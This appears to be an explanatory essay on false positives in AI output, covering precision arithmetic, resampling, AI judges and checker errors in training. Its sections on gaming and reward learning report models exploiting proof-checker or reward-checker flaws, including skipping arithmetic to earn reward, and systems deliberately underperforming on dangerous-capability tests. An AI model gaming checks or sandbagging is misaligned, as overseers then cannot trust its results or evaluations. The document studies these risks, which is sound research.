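# Tolerance for false positives as a criterion for where AI output can be trusted

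## What a false positive is and when it does no harm

A false positive is a wrong result that some procedure presents as right. AI systems produce many of them, such as reports of bugs that are not bugs, proofs with a gap, and molecules that turn out to do nothing. Whether they do harm depends mostly on whether somebody can find them before relying on them.

Suppose an AI system reports 100 suspected bugs in a program. Only 5 are real, but a programmer can test each report in a minute. After an hour and forty minutes, the programmer has five real bugs and, if the test is reliable, no false ones. Now suppose a second system gives 100 judgements on research questions, of which 95 are right, but nobody can tell which 95. The five errors stay mixed in with the correct judgements and carry over into any work that relies on them. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in *Structured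 programming* (1969) that if each of a program's N parts is right with probability p, the whole program is right with a probability of at most p^N. By the same calculation, with p at 0.95, a plan that relies on ten of the judgements has about a 60% chance of having all ten right, and the chance falls to about 36% for a plan that relies on twenty.

So the first system may well be safer to use, but the second is more valuable to someone who wants a decent guess and loses little by being wrong.

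*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) found the same effect in financial services. It tested four AI models on six kinds of document work and measured how much of the output a person would have to review to keep errors below 1%. When the models simply did the task, they got 96.2% of items right, but a person would still have to review everything because nothing in the output marked the doubtful items. When the models also had to cite a source passage and state a confidence for each item, accuracy slipped to 94.8%, but the share needing review fell to 49%. The error limit held on unseen cases in 17 of 20 configurations.

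A *candidate* is an output that an AI system presents as correct. A *check*, or checker, is any procedure that accepts or rejects candidates, such as a test run, a laboratory assay, an AI judge or a human reviewer. The *base rate* is the share of all candidates that are correct, which is 5% for the bug reports and 95% for the judgements. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

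A *raw* false positive is any wrong candidate the AI system produces, and a *surviving* false positive is one that the check accepts. The imaginary bug finder produces 95 raw false positives. Suppose the one-minute test accepts 5 of them by mistake, along with all 5 real bugs. Half of the ten accepted reports are wrong, so precision is 50%, even though the test stopped 90 of the 95 errors. The check's *false accept rate* is the share of wrong candidates it accepts, here 5 in 95. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call accepting a wrong answer incorrect acceptance, and they measure it separately from incorrect rejection, where a check throws away a correct answer. Incorrect rejection wastes good work but doesn't put errors into use.

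False positives that survive checking are the dangerous kind, partly because they are then treated as checked. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a document with 40 claims, 2 of them false, and an auditor who examines 5 claims at random. The document passes if the sample misses both errors, which happens about 76% of the time. If the document grows to 80 claims and still contains two errors, the chance of passing rises to 88%, and a pass is weaker evidence that any given claim in it is true.

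### The criterion

People can use an AI system's output without trusting the system when a check can reject wrong candidates with a reasonable amount of time and money, and the ones it misses do tolerable harm. The parts of this criterion come from several literatures rather than a single author, and the closest older statement of it is not about AI.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argued that a program should deliver a *witness* with every answer, an object that lets the user confirm that this particular answer is right. A second program, usually much simpler, takes the question, the answer and the witness, and accepts or rejects the answer. The user doesn't need to understand the main program or know whether it has bugs. Showing that one output is correct is often easy even when it is hard to show that the whole program is correct, and it is enough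 for someone who wants to use that output. McConnell and colleagues add that the user must also be able to see why the witness proves the answer, since otherwise the user has only shifted their trust from one opaque program to another.

Writers on AI have since reached similar conclusions. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, observes that an AI whose work is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to someone who can identify the other 10%. The mathematician Terence Tao says that the amount of automation one can profitably use before it turns into slop is roughly proportionate to how stringent one's verification is (The Decoder, *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*).

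No formula determines what counts as "bearable" in the criterion. Cook contrasts a recommendation engine, where an occasional bad suggestion loses a sale, with software that keeps aircraft from colliding. The engine can meet the criterion with hardly any check because the errors that get through are harmless, while the aircraft software needs a check that lets almost no errors through. It also matters whether an error is a false positive or a false negative. One of Ahuja's tasks was to screen the parties to an investment against a reference list, where a false match takes some staff time but a missed match is a regulatory incident. A tool that flags too much can be acceptable for that job even if its precision would be far too low for other uses. Judging it only by its false positives would overlook missed matches, the error the firm fears most.

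### What a check needs

Where undetected errors would be harmful, the check has to be decisive, fast, safe to run, and hard for the producer to game. It also has to require few resources and test the claim that matters. In practice, a check can be excellent on five of these criteria and fail on the sixth.

A decisive check has a false accept rate close to zero for the claim being checked. Most quick checks on AI output are not decisive, since they give a score and the user must decide what to do with it. Kiyani and colleagues work out when such a score is useful. It should be calibrated, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. It should also be sharp, meaning that it is often near 0 or 1. Calibration alone is of little use, because a checker that gives every answer the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. With a calibrated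 score, the best policy uses two thresholds. The user accepts answers above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a slower and more reliable check. A weak check can therefore save a lot of labour if a strong one is available for the doubtful cases.

Checking time should be counted per real find. At a base rate of 5%, a user runs twenty checks for each real bug, which takes twenty minutes if a check takes a minute and twenty weeks if it takes a week. Ahuja concludes that a tool is commercially worthwhile even under full review if checking is much cheaper than producing the answer, as in copying fields out of a document, but not if checking costs nearly as much as deciding. Checks also have to be fast enough to deliver a verdict before people act on the candidate. Cory-Wright, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, expects slow verification to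 become the main constraint on AI-driven science. AI systems can propose hypotheses faster than laboratories, clinical trials and peer review can process them, and each field has to verify in its own way.

A programmer can safely test a suspected exploit on an isolated copy of the software, but some candidates can only be tested by using them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses the extreme case of a powerful AI system with harmful aims. Training it and using it inside the company that built it could already lead to a loss of control, so a test after training may come too late.

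Intuitions from ordinary software mislead most about gaming. Cook says that if an AI writes a wrong proof, a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, will reject it. An error would get through only if it exploited an unknown flaw in the proof assistant. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the errors were accidental, but less so if training had rewarded the AI for getting proofs accepted, because its search for proofs would then also be, in effect, a search for flaws in the checker. Barnett and Thiergart describe gaming in the other direction, in which a system recognises a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately does badly. A milder problem arises when a model checks its own work. When Ahuja had models re-read and correct their own output, accuracy rose in 4 comparisons and fell in 11. That difference could be chance, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

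The last property is aim: a check must test for what the user needs, or work can pass it and still be unusable. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software issues that uses automated tests to decide whether an AI's code change succeeds. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports on a review of 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed those tests, by four maintainers of three open-source projects. Roughly half of the passing changes were not good enough to merge. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Some rejections concerned style, but in others the change failed to fix the issue or broke something else. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the figure does not measure what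 AI can do now.

The same gap can exist even when a check makes no mistakes. Cook looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software and found that the guarantee covered only objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. He thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to run into an error in the proof assistant.

### Claims of existence and claims of absence

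A claim that something exists can come with an object to test: a useful bug report names an input that makes the program fail, a proof can be read line by line, and a molecule can be tested in an assay. It is harder to check a claim that a program has no bugs, because there is no such object to test. Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". His reason was that a program has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all.

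Karl Popper described a version of this asymmetry in the philosophy of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no number of white swans can conclusively verify that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. "Unicorns exist" is hard to refute, because failing to find a unicorn in one place does not rule out a unicorn somewhere else. In the same way, no amount of testing will refute "There is a bug somewhere in this code", whereas a single run can settle whether "This input crashes this function" is true. Existence claims are easy to check when they come with a specific example, so an AI system that reports bugs without a way to reproduce them loses this advantage.

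Evaluations of AI systems run into the same difficulty. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that it failed under the conditions the evaluators tried. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a class of software vulnerability. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

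Even under fixed conditions, showing statistically that a model lacks a capability takes many trials. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a test of whether the model's true success rate is below a safety threshold. If the model never succeeds, evaluators need 299 independent trials to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and almost 3,000 for 0.1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations used too few trials to support their negative findings.

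Some claims of absence can be checked. McConnell and colleagues give an example about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The question is whether the points can be coloured red and blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. A "yes" comes with the colouring. A "no" is a claim of absence, because it means that none of the possible colourings works, but it can come with a closed loop that has an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible when the number of lines is odd. Anyone can check the loop without trying a single colouring.

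McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred algorithms that supply some kind of witness. They also describe finding a suitable witness as an art, and for many problems nobody has found one. Nobody has yet found one for the claim that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out a model's best performance.

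### The verifier's law

The best-known related idea comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, whose *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to fill in than to check. But adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a new diet takes seconds to propose and years to test. Preparation can make verification easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does the same for code.

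Wei's *verifier's law* holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
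5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a bare pass or fail.

The reason is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and an automatic score strengthens whatever worked. The model learns more when scores are fast, plentiful and graded. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in terms of how far an AI can "practice" a task.

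Wei's law concerns what AI can be trained to do, while the criterion concerns when people can rely on its output, so a task can meet one and not the other. Alperen Keles, whose writing on verifiability Wei recommends, objects to the strong form of the law with the example of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but a wrong answer gives no hint of how wrong it was, so Keles doubts that a model would learn the task through practice. The example doesn't count against the criterion, because a user can still check any factors an AI proposes by multiplying them.

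Disagreement in the other direction matters more for safety. A model can become very good at mathematics by practising on problems with answer keys, and then be given a question that has no key. Wei's law helps explain why the model's answer is probably right, but doesn't give the user a way to check it. Several of Wei's conditions also matter less for relying on a model's output than for training the model. A laboratory test that takes a week and returns only yes or no is a poor training signal, but it may be all a chemist needs before ordering a larger batch.

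The evidence on where the criterion holds includes formal analysis, experiments with checkers that make mistakes, and records of work in security, mathematics, laboratory screening and fields where no quick check exists. For alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, the evidence so far consists of trials with AI agents and arguments about what nobody can yet measure.

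## The arithmetic of filtering noisy output

How strict a check has to be depends mainly on how rare correct candidates are. Write p for the base rate, f for the false accept rate, and t for the true accept rate, which is the share of correct candidates that the check accepts. A random candidate is both correct and accepted with probability tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p), so

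precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

If 1% of an AI system's candidates are correct, 10,000 candidates include 100 correct ones and 9,900 wrong ones. A check that accepts 90% of the correct ones keeps 90 of them.

| False accept rate | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1 | 99% |

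When there are 99 wrong candidates for every right one, a check that stops 99% of errors but also rejects a few right candidates will accept slightly more wrong candidates than right ones. As a rough rule, most accepted candidates are right only if the false accept rate is below the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that are right. The check must therefore be very strict when right candidates are rare.

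Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends working in odds to make the calculation easier. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are the odds before the check multiplied by t/f. In the second row of the table, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the check multiplies them by 90 to give 90 to 99. Since t cannot exceed 100%, most of the possible improvement comes from lowering f. Raising t from 90% to 100% improves the odds by a ninth, while cutting f from 1% to 0.1% improves them tenfold. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) make this point central to their account of AI-generated science in *Phantom Evidence*, arguing that a convincing result is weak evidence if the same process would often produce one when there is nothing to find.

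Pauker was commenting on *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), which applied the formula to research, with a test of statistical significance as the check. In one example, a study tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and about ten of them have one. With a true accept rate of 60% and a false accept rate of 5%, a variant that passes has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being truly linked to schizophrenia. Ioannidis then supposes that selective analysis and reporting turn a tenth of the would-be negative results into positive ones. The chance falls to 4.4 in 10,000, because the effective false accept rate rises to 14.5% while the true accept rate rises only slightly.

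The base rate can also fall during a search. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that generates candidates, keeps those a verifier accepts, and retrains on them. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new correct candidates become rarer, and a verifier whose false accept rate was once tolerable starts to accept errors faster than discoveries. The paper calls this the contamination trap. In the example above, a check with a false accept rate of 0.1% gives 90% precision when 1% of candidates are new and correct, but only 47% when 0.1% are.

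### Benefits, harms and the price of a check

Whether 90% precision is good enough depends on what an error costs. Let B be the benefit of accepting a correct candidate and C the harm of accepting a wrong one, and count a rejection as zero. If an accepted candidate is correct with probability q, accepting it brings qB − (1 − q)C on average. This is positive only when

q > C / (B + C)

If a wrong acceptance does eight times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 8/9, or 89%. At a base rate of 1%, the check in the table would need a false accept rate below about 0.11%, which means accepting fewer than one in 880 wrong candidates.

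Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general form of this rule for machine classifiers and notes that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment even when it is most likely legitimate. In medicine the threshold is often below one half. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, describe a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing the rule into the tests that developers use to compare AI models. The instructions might specify one point for a right answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for "I don't know", so that answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 90%.

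Vickers and colleagues also compare any test with two policies that need no test, treating everybody and treating nobody. The same comparison is useful for AI output. With C at 8B and a base rate of 1%, accepting every candidate loses 7.9B per candidate on average. Adding the check with a 1% false accept rate cuts the loss to 0.07B, but accepting nothing loses nothing, so the user would do better to ignore the AI system. Only the two strictest checks in the table do better than accepting nothing, and the 0.1% check does only slightly better.

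The calculations so far have treated the check as free. Suppose B is $1,000 and C is $8,000. The strictest check in the table, with 99% precision, then yields $8.21 per candidate before its own cost. If each check costs $10, running it on every candidate loses money, even though almost everything it accepts is correct, because the user pays for about 111 checks per accepted correct candidate. A check that never accepted an error would still lose money, since it would yield only $9 per candidate before its cost.

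Running a cheap check first can make the project profitable. Suppose the check with a 10% false accept rate costs 50 cents per candidate. On 10,000 candidates, it costs $5,000 and passes 90 correct and 990 wrong ones, which raises the base rate from 1% to 8.3%. Running the $10 check on those 1,080 costs another $10,800 and leaves 81 correct candidates and, on average, 0.1 wrong ones. The user ends up about $64,000 ahead, whereas running the expensive check on everything loses about $18,000. This assumes that errors that pass the cheap check are no more likely than other errors to pass the expensive one.

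Checking AI output still costs money when generating it becomes cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work will fall much faster than the cost of human verification, and that this gap will push firms into using unverified output. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes a related market failure. Inspection is worthwhile only if the inspector's ability to tell good work from bad, multiplied by the difference in quality, exceeds the cost of inspecting. Otherwise, buyers stop inspecting and pay a price based on average quality, which drives out producers whose careful work costs more.

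### Drawing more candidates

Someone who needs one right answer can keep generating candidates until the check accepts one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often this works. The user generates N candidates for a single task and submits one at random from those the check accepts. If it accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure. With a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p),

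success after N candidates = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar's proof puts the candidates in random order and takes the first accepted one, which is equivalent to choosing at random among the accepted ones. Each candidate has a chance s of being accepted, so the check rejects all N with probability (1 − s)^N and accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. The candidate the user submits is correct with probability a/s, which is the precision. Adding candidates brings the chance of an acceptance closer to 1 but doesn't change a/s, so the probability of success levels off at a/s, the *precision ceiling*.

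For the check with a 1% false accept rate, a is 0.009 and s is 0.0189, so the ceiling is 48%. The success rate is about 8% with ten candidates, 41% with a hundred, and nearly 48% with a thousand. A hundred candidates include at least one correct answer 63% of the time, so many correct answers are already being lost at the checking stage. With a false accept rate of 0.01%, the success rate is 59% after a hundred candidates and approaches 99% as more are added. The two checks perform almost identically with only ten candidates, so a small trial can make a mediocre check look fine.

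Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that generating more answers cannot lower the false accept rate, because every answer goes through the same check. They also work out when to stop generating answers if wrong acceptances do harm. Tasks differ in difficulty, and a rejection suggests that the task is hard. If all tasks were equally hard, precision would be the same at every attempt, so a user with free attempts should either continue until an answer passes or never start.

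Stroebl and colleagues base their calculation on figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on a set of short programming problems. On each attempt, Llama has an 87% chance of solving a problem in the easier 58% of the set and a 13% chance on the rest. The check accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program accepted on the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% if the first program is rejected and the second accepted, and to 42% if the first two are rejected and the third accepted. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the user should stop after one, and if it does eight times as much, the user should not start. In the accompanying experiments, with harm set at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer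 for all four models tested, even though computing was treated as free.

Many systems submit the highest-scoring candidate instead of choosing among those that pass. Iyengar shows that the ceiling on the success rate is then the precision among candidates with the very highest scores, which may be higher or lower than the average. Suppose 5% of correct candidates get a perfect score, but so does one wrong candidate in a thousand, because of a flaw in the scoring. At a base rate of 1%, about a third of the candidates with perfect scores are correct. With enough candidates, the system will nearly always submit one with a perfect score, so its success rate approaches one third, however well lower scores separate correct candidates from wrong ones.

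### When false rejections matter

If a check has a false accept rate close to zero, rejecting correct candidates mainly means the user has to sample more. In the example, with f at 0.01%, halving t from 90% to 45% raises the number of candidates needed per accepted correct one from about 111 to about 222, but lowers precision only from 99% to 98%. Stroebl and colleagues make the same point about proof checkers, where one can generate proofs until a correct one passes.

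With a weaker check the loss is larger, because more wrong candidates pass while the user waits for a correct one to be accepted. At f = 1%, halving t cuts the ceiling from 48% to 31%. A stricter setting that rejects more correct candidates can still be worthwhile if it also removes enough errors. One that halves t but cuts f from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 48% to 82%.

False rejections also matter when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied an AI agent that fixes software issues, with another AI model scoring its fixes. With one fix per issue, submitting every fix resolved 32.5% of issues, while submitting only those that scored at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the filter rejected some good fixes and the agent had no others to submit. That comparison counts a wrong fix and no fix as equally bad, so it leaves out the filter's main benefit, which is avoiding wrong fixes. False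 rejections are worse in two other cases. A check may reject every correct answer to a particular task, and then more sampling doesn't help, though Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether this happens in practice. And when the danger is missing something, as in Ahuja's screening task, each false rejection may itself be the harm.

### Several checkers with shared errors

How much a second check reduces false acceptances depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two checks each have f at 1% and t at 90%, and the user requires both to accept. If their errors are independent, the joint false accept rate is 0.01% and precision is 99%. If the second check also accepts one in ten of the wrong candidates that the first accepts, the joint false accept rate is 0.1% and precision is 89%. If both checks always make the same mistakes, precision stays at 48%, the same as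 with one check.

Independent confirmation is therefore very valuable. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (2007) extends Ioannidis's calculation to ten studies of the same question and finds that requiring two or three positive results gives much higher precision than requiring only one. If ten teams each use a 5% false accept rate and a single positive result from any of them is enough, the false accept rate for the group is 40%.

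Majority votes fall between these rules, and adding voters can make them worse. Iyengar writes F₁ and T₁ for the false and true accept rates of one call to a judge, and Fₖ and Tₖ for those of a majority of k calls. The majority has a lower precision ceiling than the single call exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

In words, extra judges lower precision if they multiply wrong acceptances by more than they multiply correct ones.

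In his example, 40% of the answers are correct. Every judge accepts the same 90% of the correct answers and rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive, and a judge accepts these 75% of the time and the rest 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of the wrong answers, and precision is 56%. In a very large panel, the persuasive wrong answers always win a majority and the others never do, so the panel accepts 60% of the wrong answers. It still accepts 90% of the correct ones, so precision drops to 50%.

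The result reverses if each judge has a 60% chance of accepting any correct answer. A large panel then accepts all the correct answers, and precision rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel also accepts more wrong answers than one judge would. With real AI judges, Iyengar found that extra votes helped on one set of questions but did not help on another. Asking one model repeatedly has a similar limit. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that when a model ranks its own solutions, more computing makes the rankings steadier, but some wrong solutions still score above correct ones.

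### Unknown error rates and unbounded harm

This arithmetic assumes that f is a known, stable number that applies to the whole procedure, which is often untrue. Kamitani and Shirakawa consider a process that produces a convincing result 2% of the time when there is nothing to find. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses and reports the best one, the chance of a convincing but empty result rises to 33%, so anyone who uses the 2% figure will badly overrate the finding. Their remedy is a *negative control*, which means running the entire procedure, including the choice of what to report, on data known to lack the effect and counting how often it still produces a convincing result.

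Measuring a small f takes many wrong candidates. In the example with C at 8B, f had to be below about 0.11%. To show that with 95% confidence, a user would need to run the check on about 2,640 known wrong candidates without a single acceptance, by the same calculation that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use for dangerous capabilities. Those candidates must also resemble the ones the check will be used on. Iyengar advises measuring f again whenever the generator changes, because stronger models' wrong answers tend to pass a fixed test more often. His success formula also assumes that candidates for the same task are independent, so a hundred near-copies of one answer count as far fewer than a hundred draws.

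If a user knows only that f is between 0.01% and 10%, precision could be anywhere from 99% down to 8%, so the user can't tell whether it meets a threshold of 89%. The cautious approach is to calculate precision using the highest plausible f. If the result is below the threshold, the user can put accepted candidates through a better check or keep them for uses where a mistake does little harm.

When the possible harm is catastrophic, testing cannot show that a check is reliable enough. If C is a million times B, an accepted candidate must be correct with a probability above 99.9999%. At a base rate of 1%, f would have to be below about one in 110 million, and demonstrating that by trial would take about 330 million wrong candidates. Combining several weaker checks could reach that figure in theory, but only if their errors were independent to a degree that is just as hard to demonstrate. The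 threshold rule also relies on averages, which are a reasonable guide for someone who can absorb a loss, but not when one wrong acceptance could end the enterprise. If nobody can put an upper limit on C, no precision short of 100% is enough. The remaining options are to find a check whose reliability rests on proof, to test the candidate where a failure can do only limited damage, or not to use it.

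## Experiments with checkers that make mistakes

To measure how often a check accepts wrong answers, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and in ordinary use nobody has a list of them. Benchmarks are sets of tasks with known answers, so researchers can use a fallible check to select among an AI system's answers to those tasks, then compare the selections with the answer key and count the false positives.

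### Resampling until the tests pass

Stroebl and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024 with HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python problems. Each problem comes with a few unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. These tests miss many mistakes, so other researchers had written much larger sets of tests for the same problems. The experiment used the original tests as the checker and counted a program as a false positive if it passed them but failed the larger set. For example, one HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

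The experiment tested the popular idea that a cheap, weak model can match an expensive one by trying again until something passes. Many of the weaker models could not, even with unlimited attempts, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's unchecked programs from a single attempt. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Much of this came from coding problems with poor tests, but such problems were common. The tests' precision was below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval problems.

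To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave a model one point for a correct accepted program, deducted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a wrong one, and gave zero if no program was accepted. They generated 200 programs per problem, shuffled their order 1,000 times, and calculated the average score for every limit on attempts up to 200. Extra attempts could only help when there was no penalty for errors. With a penalty, the score peaked early, often at fewer than ten attempts, and then fell. If the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. The problems left after a few rejections were mostly hard ones, as in the researchers' calculation for Llama 3.1 8B. The decline was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gentle for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

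The larger tests are also imperfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors in AI training, describes an audit of MBPP by Zhang. Only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set turned out to be wrong. The MBPP results may therefore overstate how many wrong programs passed the original tests, though Stroebl and colleagues had already removed 28 problems on which every accepted program failed the larger tests.

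### Correct answers that the check fails to pick

A weak check also leaves correct answers unused. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each of 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, 10,000 times. At least one answer was right for 98.44% of the problems. The researchers then tried to pick an answer without the answer key by taking the most common one, using a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers), or combining the two. Going from 100 answers per problem to 10,000 hardly helped. The largest improvement for any method was from 40.50% of problems right to 41.41%.

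Iyengar analysed the same answers in 2026 and found that majority voting stayed near 43%. Voting cannot select a correct answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts if some wrong answer turns up more often. A better check could have used the reasoning behind the answers. When Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that had reached the right answer on an easier benchmark, the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them.

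Extra attempts helped much more where an automatic test existed. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. Those figures count every change that passes the tests as a success, including any false positives. The tests were also inconsistent for 11.3% of the issues, where the same change could pass on one run and fail on the next.

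Many tasks have no automatic test, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. Iyengar's study covers 26 models and six kinds of checker, including eight AI judges, and uses answers and verdicts that other researchers had published. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, a judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 51% of the wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

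Adding judges does little to correct an error that most of them share. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate to 95.5% for correct answers and 53.4% for wrong ones, and the share of problems solved barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates per question. The value of a panel therefore depends on the questions, and users have to measure it for each kind of task. Larger panels of better judges may also share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Kohli in which nine leading AI judges were worth about two independent votes.

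### Better generators make errors that are harder to catch

Iyengar repeated the comparison of weak and strong models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. A strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, but it writes so few of them that they can still make up a smaller share of the accepted programs.

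Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With the false accept rates above, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's, so switching to the strong model still improves the accepted output. But a user who still assumes a false accept rate of 1.5% would expect only about 0.2% to be wrong, which is too low by a factor of about twenty.

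AI judges show a similar pattern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge all the answers without seeing the key. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the strong model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so their wrong solutions looked correct.

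When strong models wrote the answers, filtering them with GPT-4o raised accuracy by at most ten percentage points, and a far smaller judge did nearly as well. Zhou and colleagues found that, on hard problems, judges tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the one given, so a judge that cannot solve the problem also rejects correct solutions.

Part of the effect may be easy to fix when a check gives a score instead of a pass or fail. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the stronger model than from the weaker one. The pattern disappeared when he set a separate passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers would pass. The stronger model's answers had been scoring higher whether they were right or wrong. Unit tests have no passing score to adjust, so a user would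 have to write better tests.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

In the cases so far, the check's mistakes have not affected how the AI system behaves. In reinforcement learning they do, because the check determines the rewards. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error then matters more than the error rate. *Random* errors are unrelated to the answer's content, while *exploitable* errors depend on some feature that the model can learn to produce.

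Random errors mostly slow learning. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. A correct answer earns a reward with probability t, the true accept rate, and a wrong one with probability f, the false accept rate. Correct answers earn more on average as long as t is larger than f, and in theory the speed of learning is proportional to t − f. If the checker is wrong 40% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, t is 60% and f is 40%. Learning should then be a fifth as fast as with a perfect checker, but training still favors correct answers.

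Lv and colleagues, one of the groups in the survey, reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, and correct rewards raised it to 75.9%. When half of the rewards were reversed, t equaled f and the model learned nothing. Not every model tolerates this much error. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed. Random errors can also lower the final result when the amount of training is fixed.

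A model can learn to trigger a checker's errors if they follow a pattern, but not if they are random. If a checker accepts every answer with a certain feature, wrong answers with that feature get the full reward, so training makes the feature more common and the false accept rate rises. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with sums of decimal numbers, for which a perfect checker is easy to write. They added faults to the checker and tracked the model's true accuracy during training.

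With the perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. It levelled off at 64.3% when the checker also accepted any answer containing one particular word, and fell to 0.6% with a different word. The results differed because each word came with a different habit. With the first word, the model still did the arithmetic and added the word to its answer. Once nearly every answer earned a reward, training no longer pushed it to improve. The second word belonged to a style of answering in which the model made up the final number, so training rewarded it for skipping the arithmetic.

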